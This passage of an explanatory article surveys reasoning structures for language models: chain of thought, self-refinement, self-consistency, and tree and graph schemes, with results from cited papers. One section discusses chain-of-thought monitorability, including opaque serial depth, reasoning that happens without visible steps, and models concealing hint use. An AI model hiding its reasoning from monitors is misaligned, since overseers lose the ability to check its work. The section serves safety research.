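# Reasoning structures for language models: single pass, revision, voting, branching and graphs of thoughts

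## What a reasoning structure is

A reasoning structure is the pattern of dependencies among the pieces of text that a language model generates to reach an answer. A model can answer a question at once, or it can write out intermediate steps, revise a draft, make several attempts and compare them, or solve parts of a task separately and combine the results. Each procedure creates a different pattern of dependencies, which researchers draw as a graph and many papers call a "topology". Most of the well-known procedures date from 2022 to 2024, when users had to prompt models to write intermediate steps. Developers now train models to write them by default, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*.

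### How a model generates text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four tokens: "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. This repeats until the model generates a special token that marks the end of the reply.

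The context is all the text the model can read while it generates. It begins with a system prompt, in which the developer sets the model's role and tone, and any earlier conversation. Then comes the prompt, which is the text of the user's request. Each token the model generates is added to the context, so early words affect the probabilities of later ones. Contexts can now hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. The model's weights stay fixed while it answers, so the context is its only record of the task. Information from one conversation is not available in the next unless someone puts the text back into the context. A call is one request and its reply.

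The same prompt can produce different replies because most systems draw each token at random according to its probability. A reply drawn this way is called a sample, and two samples from the same prompt can diverge at any token. The alternative, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token, but it tends to produce generic and repetitive text.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The network gives each token a score u, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(u/τ), where τ is the temperature. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-token example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at τ = 1 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10 the four tokens are almost equally likely. Callers cannot always choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the parameters that Anthropic's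 Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

Even a temperature of 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, does not guarantee a fixed reply. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they began to differ, with 992 replies giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This happened because the server processes many users' requests as a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. With arithmetic that does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. Anyone comparing two schemes on a hosted model should therefore expect some variation that the schemes did not cause.

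### One call in five steps

Most of what separates one scheme from another happens just before and just after the model runs. Besta, Memedi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, a survey whose journal version appeared in December 2025, break a call into five steps. With simplified names for their functions, the steps are:

1. q = pre(p). The system preprocesses the user's prompt p, for instance by adding instructions, retrieved documents or the output of a script.
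2. c = add(q, c₀). The processed prompt joins c₀, the context left over from the previous call. At the first call c₀ is empty.
3. o = model(c). The model generates its output token by token, as described above.
4. r = post(o). The system postprocesses the output, for instance by checking it against a content policy.
5. c₁ = keep(c, r). The system updates the context again, and c₁ becomes the starting point for the next call.

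Steps 2 and 5 determine what text the model receives in the next call. If a program sends the same question three times and clears the context each time, it gets three independent attempts. If it keeps the whole context, the second and third replies can build on the first or copy it.

OpenAI's reasoning models are a commercial example of the fifth step. A reasoning model is trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, the tokens in that chain take up room in the context and are billed, but the system discards them between the steps of a conversation and passes only the input and the visible output to the next call.

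A developer who runs an open model such as LLaMA or uses OpenAI's API specifies much of this processing, but in a chat product such as ChatGPT, the provider does.

### From text to nodes and arrows

Besta and colleagues define a thought as "a semantic unit of task resolution", meaning one step towards solving the task. The definition is deliberately loose, so a thought may be a sentence in an argument, an equation, a plan for an essay, a paragraph or a sorted list of numbers. A reasoning structure is a graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of thoughts (the nodes) and E is a set of ordered pairs of thoughts (the arrows). The pair (x, y) belongs to E if y depends on x.

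A small arithmetic puzzle shows how this works. In the Game of 24, the player receives four numbers and must combine them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once, to reach 24. Brackets are allowed. The puzzle became a standard test after Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, used it to compare ways of prompting. Their solved instance has the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, and the answer (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. Written as intermediate steps, with the numbers still available after each one, the solution is:

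- A: 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10)
- B: 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 4, 6)
- C: 4 × 6 = 24

Call the four starting numbers X. The answer above can be drawn as a chain, X → A → B → C, because each line starts from the numbers left over from the previous line. It can also be drawn to show which numbers each line uses in its arithmetic. B uses only numbers from the original four, so it does not need A. The arrows are then X → A, X → B, A → C and B → C, and C merges two separate results.

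A third reading is possible because two 4s are available when the model writes B, one from the start and one from step A, and the text does not show which one B uses. If B uses the 4 from step A, then B depends on A, and the three lines compute 4 × (10 − (13 − 9)), which also equals 24. So a few lines of correct working can be compatible with several different graphs.

The ambiguity comes from what an arrow means. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the scheme of that name, defines an arrow strictly, as meaning that the prompt explicitly told the model to use one thought in making another. When a program makes a separate call for each thought, its records show where those arrows go. A single reply has no such record. The model can read every earlier line as it writes the next, so whoever draws the graph has to interpret where the arrows go. Even an arrow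 in the strict sense shows only that the model was given the earlier thought and told to use it. Finding out whether the thought affected the result takes an experiment.

Dividing a reply into thoughts is just as open to interpretation. Yao and colleagues note that ordinary chain-of-thought prompting leaves unclear whether a thought is a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph. Work from 2026 on the long replies of reasoning models has the same problem. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) treats each sentence as a node, splits a sentence where two clauses do different jobs, and only allows arrows from earlier text to later text. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes attempts to find the boundaries automatically from numerical representations of meaning. The resulting groups often followed sentence length and stock connecting phrases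 more than the reasoning. None of the methods gave boundaries stable enough to use, so the researchers used fixed rules instead. A graph extracted from a single reply therefore depends partly on the rule used to divide the reply, and two studies that use different rules are not measuring quite the same thing.

Open-ended writing fits the scheme unchanged. A paragraph's plan, first draft and revised draft can each be a node, with arrows from plan to draft and from draft to revision. In such cases, Besta, Blach and colleagues label the nodes by kind to distinguish plans from paragraphs.

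Revision can be drawn in two ways. The survey gives each version its own node, with an arrow from old to new, while *Graph of Thoughts* draws a loop from a thought back to itself. This choice affects whether chains and trees can represent revision. *Reasoning Topology Matters* (2026) argues that they cannot represent a cycle of hypothesis, test and revision because they contain no loops, but that holds only if a revised hypothesis counts as the same node. If each version has its own node, the cycle becomes an ordinary chain, because later text cannot have influenced earlier text. The paper's own experiments found no loops in the structures that the model generated.

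Some text in a prompt is not part of the solution. Users often include a few solved examples to show the model what a solution looks like, and each example can have a small structure of its own. To separate these from the solution, Besta and colleagues count a thought as part of the solution if a path of arrows leads to it from the task statement.

### How to classify a scheme

A scheme is a complete method, consisting of a reasoning structure, the prompts that produce it and the order of the model calls. The survey by Besta and colleagues sorts schemes by a set of questions, five of which matter most here.

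The survey distinguishes three shapes of reasoning structure, chains, trees and graphs, each a special case of the next. In a chain, each thought leads to at most one other. In a tree, a thought can have several successors but only one parent. In a general graph, as *How can Graphs Help Large Language Models?* (2026) explains, a thought can also have several parents, which makes it possible to merge thoughts. A direct answer with no intermediate steps is a graph with a single node. In the survey's example, a Game of 24 with the numbers 14, 8, 8 and 2, the model immediately replies ((14 − 8) / 2) × 8 = 24.

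Some reasoning structures, called single-prompt, fit within one prompt or reply. Multi-prompt structures use several calls to the model, so a program or person has to pass text from one call to the next.

A reasoning structure can be explicit or implicit. An explicit structure names its nodes and arrows, for example as a list of connections, while an implicit one leaves them to be inferred from the prose. In the survey's table, single-prompt structures are nearly always implicit and multi-prompt ones explicit, as expected, because a program that sends many calls must keep track of which text goes into which call.

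The user can set the whole reasoning structure in advance (manual), the model can decide it while working (automatic), or the two can share the decision (semi-automatic). *Framework of Thoughts* (Fricke, Malberg and Groh, 2026) applies the survey's categories to fifteen well-known schemes and classifies eleven as semi-automatic, three as automatic and one, Graph of Thoughts, as manual.

A reasoning structure sets the order in which the work proceeds, and the same tree allows several orders. Breadth-first search extends every partial solution it has kept by one step before going deeper. Depth-first search follows one line until it succeeds or fails, then backs up and tries another.

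By these criteria, chain-of-thought prompting is a single-prompt, implicit, semi-automatic chain. Tree of Thoughts is usually a multi-prompt, explicit, semi-automatic tree that can follow different schedules.

Shape alone is a weak guide to what a scheme does. The survey classifies both self-consistency and Skeleton-of-Thought as trees of depth one, but they use their branches differently. Self-consistency samples several complete solutions to the same problem and returns the most frequent answer. Skeleton-of-Thought drafts an outline, expands its points in parallel, and keeps all the expansions as parts of one text.

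### Operations and thoughts

Fricke and colleagues deal with this by drawing two graphs for every run. In the execution graph, the nodes are operations, such as a call to the model, a run of a tool, a scoring step or a filter, and the arrows carry thoughts from one operation to the next. In the reasoning graph, the nodes are thoughts, and an arrow means that one thought may have influenced another. A function maps each thought to the operation that produced it. The execution graph can include operations that have not run yet, while the reasoning graph contains only existing thoughts.

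Their example is a Game of 24 with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. A "propose" operation generates possible first steps, such as 1 + 2 = 3, which leaves 3, 3 and 4, or 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 1, 4 and 6. In a "value" operation, the model estimates how likely each set of remaining numbers is to reach 24, and a "filter" operation keeps the best candidates. The cycle repeats until one number remains, giving a solution such as (4 × (2 × 3)) ÷ 1 = 24. Repeating this short routine produces a tree of equations, most of whose branches do not reach 24.

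*Graph of Thoughts* already made a similar split between a fixed plan of operations and a changing record of thoughts. In the newer framework, an operation can also add or remove later operations during the run, so the plan doesn't have to be complete at the start.

Distinguishing the two graphs also helps in interpreting running times. Fricke and colleagues ran Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Executing the operations one after another took 782 seconds per puzzle on average. Using the same search method but running independent operations at the same time took 31 seconds, at the same cost of about 30 US cents. A reported running time therefore depends on the software that runs a scheme as well as on its reasoning structure.

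The table below lists the main families of schemes. In it, an evaluator is whatever scores a thought or an answer, which can be the model itself, another model, a program or a person.

| Family | Definition |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | One call returns the answer without intermediate steps. |
| Chain of thought | One reply contains written steps followed by the answer. |
| Self-refinement | The model drafts, criticises the draft and rewrites it. |
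| Self-consistency | The scheme samples several chains of thought and returns the most frequent final answer. |
| Choosing or combining drafts | An evaluator picks one of several drafts, or a further call writes a new text from them. |
| Splitting and merging | Separate calls solve parts of the task, and a final step joins the results. |
| Tree of thoughts | The scheme proposes several next steps, scores them and extends the promising ones. |
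| Graph of thoughts | A new thought can draw on any earlier thoughts, so branches can merge as well as split. |

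## Single pass: a direct answer or one chain of thought

The simplest schemes make one call and use the reply as it comes. In direct (or input-output) prompting, the model reads a question x and immediately generates an answer y, so the answer is a single draw from the distribution p(y | x). In chain-of-thought prompting, the model first writes steps z₁, z₂, …, zₙ and then the answer, all in one sequence. The probability of the whole reply is a product:

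p(z₁, …, zₙ, y | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · … · p(y | x, z₁, …, zₙ)

Each step depends on the question and on every step before it. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shortens the formula to P(R | Q) · P(A | R, Q), where Q is the question, R the whole chain and A the answer. The chain can help or harm the answer through the second factor, because the model draws its answer from a distribution that depends on the chain.

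*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Under direct prompting, the model answered 27. With chain-of-thought prompting, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly.

### How to prompt for a chain

Wei and colleagues used few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question. Ordinarily, each example is a question and its answer. They inserted a worked solution between the two, and the model imitated the format. They wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for four of their five sets of maths word problems.

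The best-known result comes from testing PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems. Direct few-shot prompting solved about 18% of the problems and chain-of-thought prompting about 57%. That beat the previous record, set by a version of GPT-3 trained on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its answers. The exact wording of the examples in the prompt mattered little. Chains written by three different people, chains in a terser style and chains taken at random from GSM8K's training set all beat direct prompting by a wide margin.

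The gains from chain of thought appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. On the easiest problem set, where one operation gives the answer, the chain brought a very small gain or a loss.

Zero-shot prompting leaves out the examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model wrote a chain with no prescribed format. A second call then extracted the answer from the chain, so the original version was not strictly a single pass. The user no longer has to write examples for each kind of task, but gives up control over what the steps look like.

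Plan-first prompting asks the model to write a plan, such as an outline for an essay, and then carry it out in the same reply. In the formula, z₁ is now the plan, and the model generates everything after it with the plan in context. The model is then less likely to skip a step or lose track of the goal, but a bad plan also stays in context for the rest of the reply. Reasoning models have made all three kinds of prompt less necessary, since they write a chain of thought without being told to.

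### Why written steps add computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, and the top layer gives the probabilities for the next token. A network with 100 layers can therefore do only 100 layers of sequential computation before it has to produce a token, however hard the question is. A longer context adds some arithmetic within each layer, because there is more text to process, but it doesn't add layers.

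Writing a step gets around this limit. Once "23 − 20 = 3" is in the context, the network can start again from the bottom layer with the 3 as an input. A chain of 200 tokens gives it 200 further passes, each of which can build on earlier results.

AI safety researchers use the term "opaque serial depth" for the length of the longest path through a model's computation that does not pass through something a person can interpret, such as a written token. The measure comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* discusses it. A chain of thought lengthens the total path without lengthening the opaque stretches.

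The added computation takes time. A chain of k steps needs at least k extra tokens, which the model must generate one after another, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 explains in *AI真能学会心算？* (2026). Faster hardware shortens each pass, but the passes cannot run in parallel because each needs the token before it.

### What a chain can compute

Xu and Sato (2026) formalize the argument about serial computation in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. They describe a problem as a computation graph without loops, in which some nodes hold the inputs and every other node applies a function to the results of the nodes that point to it. The graph's size is the number of nodes, and its depth is the number of arrows on the longest path from an input to an output. The Game of 24 solution from the previous section, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4), has four input nodes, three operation nodes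 and a depth of two.

They prove that a transformer writing a chain of thought can evaluate such a graph node by node, in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size. They prove this by constructing a network that does it. At each step, an attention layer (the part of a transformer that looks back at earlier tokens) fetches the results the next node needs, and a feedforward layer applies the node's function. The network then writes the result as the next token, so later steps can use it.

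The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The graph's size grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n.
- A reasonably small network can approximate each node's function, using numbers stored in about log n bits.
- Each input length may have its own model. This is a standard assumption in the theory of circuits, but a real model has one set of weights for every question.

The theorem is also about which computations a network can perform with some choice of weights. Training may never find those weights, and a trained model may make mistakes at steps that a perfect network would get right.

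Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates can take majority votes. Xu and Sato also rely on a result by Li and colleagues (2024) that a transformer is still limited to TC⁰ if its chain grows only as log n, where n is the length of the input. The chain therefore has to grow faster than log n to extend the class of problems the transformer can solve. This does not rule out that three written lines help with a particular puzzle.

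The theorem implies that a plain chain can evaluate a computation graph even when the graph splits and merges, because every earlier result stays in the context. In the Game of 24 example, the multiplication combines two separate results, and the model can read both. Schemes with trees and graphs therefore need a justification other than expressing computations that a chain cannot, such as fewer mistakes, more varied attempts or greater speed. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions, which a chain writes out one by one, but it takes only ten rounds if all the additions in a round happen at once.

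### How errors build up

A longer chain of thought has more steps that can go wrong. If each step is right 98% of the time, errors are independent and no later step corrects them, the probability that all twenty steps in a chain are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. For a hundred steps, it is about 13%. To get all twenty steps right 90% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

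Real chains depart from this calculation in several ways. Errors cluster in hard problems, so accuracy can vary widely between problems even when the average is 98%. Suppose that every step is right in the easy half of the problems, and 96% of steps are right in the hard half. The average is still 98%, but about 72% of twenty-step chains are now free of errors.

Correcting errors makes a bigger difference. If the model notices and corrects half of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 1% per step and the chance of getting all twenty steps right rises to 82%. But a model writing a single reply cannot delete what it has written and can only add a correction further down. Until it does, the uncorrected error is part of the context for every later step. Reasoning models learn to backtrack in this way during training.

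A wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, either. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which LaMDA 137B, another Google model, had answered a GSM8K problem correctly, and found two that had reached the right answer by coincidence. They also read 50 chains with wrong answers. Of these, 46% were nearly right, with a slip such as a miscalculation or one missing step, and the other 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence. The calculation that assumes independent slips describes the first group fairly well, but it fits poorly when a chain misreads the question in its first line.

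Longer chains are also not always a sign of harder work. Sebastian Raschka, in an article that 机器之心 translated as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, argues that stronger models write shorter chains because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. In his example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance.

### Whether the written steps carry the computation

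The case for chains of thought assumes that the model uses the steps it writes to reach its answer, so in the short formula, P(A | R, Q) must depend on R. If the model would give the same answer after any plausible chain, the steps don't contribute to the answer, however sensible they look.

Wei and colleagues tested this assumption by changing what the model wrote before the answer. In one version, the model gave the answer first and the chain afterwards, and it did about as well as with direct prompting. So the chain did more than help the model recall relevant knowledge. In another version, the model wrote only dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation that solved the problem, and this also did no better than direct prompting. In a third version, the model wrote only the equation before the answer. This helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K,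 where the hard part is turning the story into an equation. For those models and problems, both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered.

Filler tokens such as dots let the network compute at more positions in parallel, but they don't add serial depth, because a dot contains no result to feed back into the bottom layer. The extra parallel computation helps only if the model has learned to use it, and early models mostly had not. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers in 2023 found that meaningless filler tokens did not improve accuracy and could reduce it in longer contexts.

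Many newer models do benefit from filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes tests on 13 models in which the filler was counting from 1 to 100. Gemini 3 Flash and the Claude Opus models gained most, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, since it got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right with no steps at all and 100% with filler. The counting contains nothing about the multiplication, so any work that produced the extra correct answers did not appear in the output. A gain in accuracy does not show what that work was, and some models may simply respond to an unusual prompt.

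Whether a model needs its written steps therefore depends on how hard the task is for that model. The clearest evidence comes from experiments with hints. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* reports a replication, across eleven models, of a finding by Emmons and colleagues. The models readily followed simple hints, even incorrect ones, but when a hint required computation to yield an answer, they had to work it out in the chain. This is what we would expect from the limit on serial depth. A chain is more likely to reveal the computation when the model needs the chain to reach its answer. On an easy question, the model may have settled on its answer before writing the first step.

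The range of questions that models can answer without written reasoning is growing. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measures this range by how long a person typically takes on tasks that a model gets right in half of its attempts. That time has been doubling about half as fast as the equivalent measure for software tasks with written reasoning, which doubles every 182 days. The two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. Some of the questions test factual recall, so memorised facts account for part of the measured ability.

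Newer models seem to have gone well past that trend. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, GPT-6 Astra wrote no steps and solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). At Redwood's rate, that rise would take roughly two to three years, though the comparison is loose because the two sets of problems differ.

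Much of a model's ability to reason without written steps comes from pretraining, when it learns to predict ordinary text. Developers track pretraining with perplexity, which measures how much probability the model gives to the tokens that actually come next. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that lower perplexity correlates with better reasoning without written steps. Some architecture changes also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that the correlation is strong.

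Additional depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation. 机器之心 reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, newer models get far more out of a similar number of consecutive operations. They may recognise patterns that older models had to work through, or do in parallel what a written chain does one step at a time.

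Developers can also deliberately train a model to carry out the steps of a chain of thought internally instead of writing them out. 机器之心 describes a proof by researchers at Berkeley and Princeton that transformers can learn to do this from a number of training examples that grows only polynomially. The limit on fixed-depth networks still applies, so this can work only for computation that fits within the network's layers.

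### When a direct answer is enough

A direct answer suits questions that take one step or depend mainly on recall. In 2022, a chain of thought already added little to one-step arithmetic. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that a chain is useful mostly for mathematics and symbolic reasoning. The best models can now solve some of those problems directly. GPT-5.5's results show that a short sum or a four-digit multiplication no longer needs written working.

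For harder mathematics, the 40-minute figure is a poor guide to when written steps can be left out. It describes the difficulty of problems that Astra can solve without writing, but someone who needs one particular answer to be right needs to know how often the model fails at that difficulty. A chain of thought also gives the reader steps to check. It remains the better choice for long calculations and for problems with many dependent conditions, which may need more sequential computation than the model's layers can perform.

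With a reasoning model, a prompt that asks only for the answer may still set off a long chain of thought that the user never sees, so a direct answer requires a setting that turns the reasoning off. Researchers who test models without reasoning steps often write the beginning of the reply themselves, so that the model has to continue with the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* notes that some companies' interfaces do not allow this, which may skew the results for their models.

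In open-ended writing, the line between steps and answer is less clear. A model that writes a letter without a plan still generates each sentence with the earlier ones in its context, so the text serves as its own chain of thought. Short replies and routine letters need little planning. A plan matters more when the opening depends on decisions about the end, as in a detective story whose first page must contain a clue to the culprit. Under direct prompting, the model has to write that page before any text in its context identifies the culprit.

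## Self-refinement: draft, criticise, rewrite

In self-refinement, a model drafts an answer, then uses further calls to criticise and rewrite it. It can therefore correct mistakes that would remain in a single reply. Whether the new version is better depends largely on where the criticism comes from, and researchers have argued about that since 2023.

### The loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the scheme its standard form. One model M does all the writing, with a different prompt p for each job:

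1. Draft. The model reads the task x and writes a first version, y₀ = M(p_draft, x).
2. Feedback. The model reads the task and the latest version and criticises it, fₜ = M(p_feedback, x, yₜ).
3. Stopping rule. The program ends the loop if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score, or if the loop has reached its limit (four rounds in the experiments).
4. Revision. Otherwise the model writes yₜ₊₁ = M(p_revise, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ), and the loop returns to step 2.

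When the model revises, its context includes every earlier version and criticism, which is meant to keep it from repeating mistakes. The prompts also contain examples of good feedback, which points to a specific phrase or line and proposes a change. In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The model's feedback is that the loop is slow and the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be faster, and the next version uses the formula.

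Madaan and colleagues tested self-refinement on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. With GPT-4, the share of programs that the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. In a task that asked for one sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, the score rose from 15.0 to 45.0. In dialogue, judges preferred the refined reply to the first draft in 74.6% of comparisons. But in maths, accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Poor feedback limited the gain, since ChatGPT responded "everything looks good" to 94% of the maths answers. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, accuracy rose by more than 5 points.

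Generic feedback was also much less useful than specific feedback. ChatGPT scored 43.2 at reversing the sentiment of a text with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over the three models, scores on the sentence task rose from 29.0 for the draft to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 for the next three versions.

### Starting over with a lesson

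Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, adapted the loop to agents, which are models that act in an environment over many steps. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. A further model call then uses the attempt and the score to write a short lesson, and the program stores at most three lessons. Unlike Self-Refine, which edits the existing text, Reflexion discards the attempt and restarts the task with the stored lessons in the actor's context.

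One task in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug, went looking for the lamp and failed. It concluded that it should go to desk 1 and find the lamp first, and its second attempt succeeded. With Reflexion, the agent completed 130 of 134 such tasks over a series of trials. The evaluator here was a simple rule under which an attempt failed if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions.

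For programming, the model wrote its own tests and ran them. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, but fell from 80% to 77% on a similar set called MBPP. The difference came from the tests. About 16% of the programs that passed them on MBPP were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, so the loop stopped too soon more often on MBPP.

Shinn and colleagues also tested the scheme with parts removed, using 50 hard Rust exercises. The full version solved 68%, compared with 60% for a single attempt. Removing the written lesson brought the result back down to 60%. Removing the tests lowered it to 52%, because the model had no signal that its program was already correct and kept making harmful edits.

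### Four sources of feedback

These experiments mix kinds of feedback that differ greatly in how much they add to the context:

- The model alone. The critic has only the task and the draft. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction.
- The model with a checklist. Someone supplies criteria, and the model applies them to its draft.
- An outside tool or test. A program runs the code or looks up a fact, and the result joins the context.
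- The true answer. A program compares the draft with a reference answer and passes on the verdict, or ends the loop once the two match.

A model that criticises its own draft tends to have the same blind spots it had when writing it. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that if an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, self-criticism cannot supply the missing fact.

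*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the source of feedback matters. It contains 1,000 problems, including law and humanities essays as well as mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. An answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met every item. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 29.5% of the problems at first. After four chances to revise, it passed 31.3% working alone, 75.8% with the checklist, and 94.7% when each round of feedback named the items it had failed. When the feedback covered only half of the items, the models fixed those but still struggled with the rest.

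The checklist result probably overstates the benefit of revision. Lee and colleagues derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so an item can reveal part of the solution. Models also wrote their first drafts without the checklist, and a model that had it from the start might have needed less revision.

A model that is reliably told its answer is wrong may still fail to correct it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models were told only whether their answer to a four-option question was right. This raised accuracy over unaided reflection, with gains ranging from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o. The models varied a lot in how often they fixed an answer they had been told was wrong. Random guessing among the other three options would fix a third of these answers.

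Tools have a similar limit, because the model has to act on what they return. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which a model checks whether its cited web links work. With GPT-5.1, 0.6% of the links in the final replies were dead. With the smaller GPT-5-nano, 7.5% were dead, because the model ran the checker and then proposed the same dead links again, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

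### When a round of revision pays

Let a be the accuracy before a round, r the probability that the round repairs a wrong answer and d the probability that it spoils a right one. The accuracy after the round is

a′ = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

Setting a′ equal to a gives the level at which repairs and losses balance, r/(r + d). Each round multiplies the distance from that level by 1 − r − d. With r = 0.20 and d = 0.05 the limit is 0.80, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap, from above as well as from below:

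| Starting accuracy | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | r/d needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.650 | 0.688 | 0.753 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.856 | 0.824 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.913 | 0.884 | 0.836 | 19 |

The last column is a/(1 − a). *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that this ratio rises steeply as accuracy increases. A model that is right 95% of the time has 19 correct answers it could spoil for every wrong one it could fix, so the same behaviour that helps a mediocre model can harm a good one.

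The rates r and d also depend on the whole procedure, not just the model. Reitich showed Llama 3.2 another model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and had it solve the problems again. With these solutions, which came from Mistral, Llama corrected 32 answers and spoiled 114. When Mistral was shown Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 answers and spoiled 10.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the formula for repeated rounds and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated r and d from one round and predicted the accuracy of the next four, and the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses the same two-state model for single problems.

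The formula assumes that r and d stay constant across rounds. This is plausible if each call receives only the latest answer, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but less plausible for Self-Refine, where the context grows. Averages over a set of questions can also shift. Once the loop has repaired the easy mistakes, the remaining wrong answers are harder to repair, so r falls.

### The case against self-correction

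In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked why a model that can recognise the right answer doesn't give it in the first place. They argued that several published gains came from the design of the experiments.

Some schemes used the true answer to decide when to stop. The loop then never changes a right answer, so d in the formula is zero and accuracy cannot fall. Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect with GPT-4 on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Reflexion's results on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, also relied on the true answer, but its programming results relied on tests the model wrote itself.

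Random guessing can look like self-correction if a signal stops revision once the answer is correct. With such a signal, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Each question has five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would fix half of the errors in two rounds and reach 87.9%.

The drop from 95.5% to 91.5% also doesn't show whether GPT-4 was bad at repairing mistakes or had very few to repair. Reitich notes that the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the round repaired between 0 and 9 answers and spoiled between 8 and 17.

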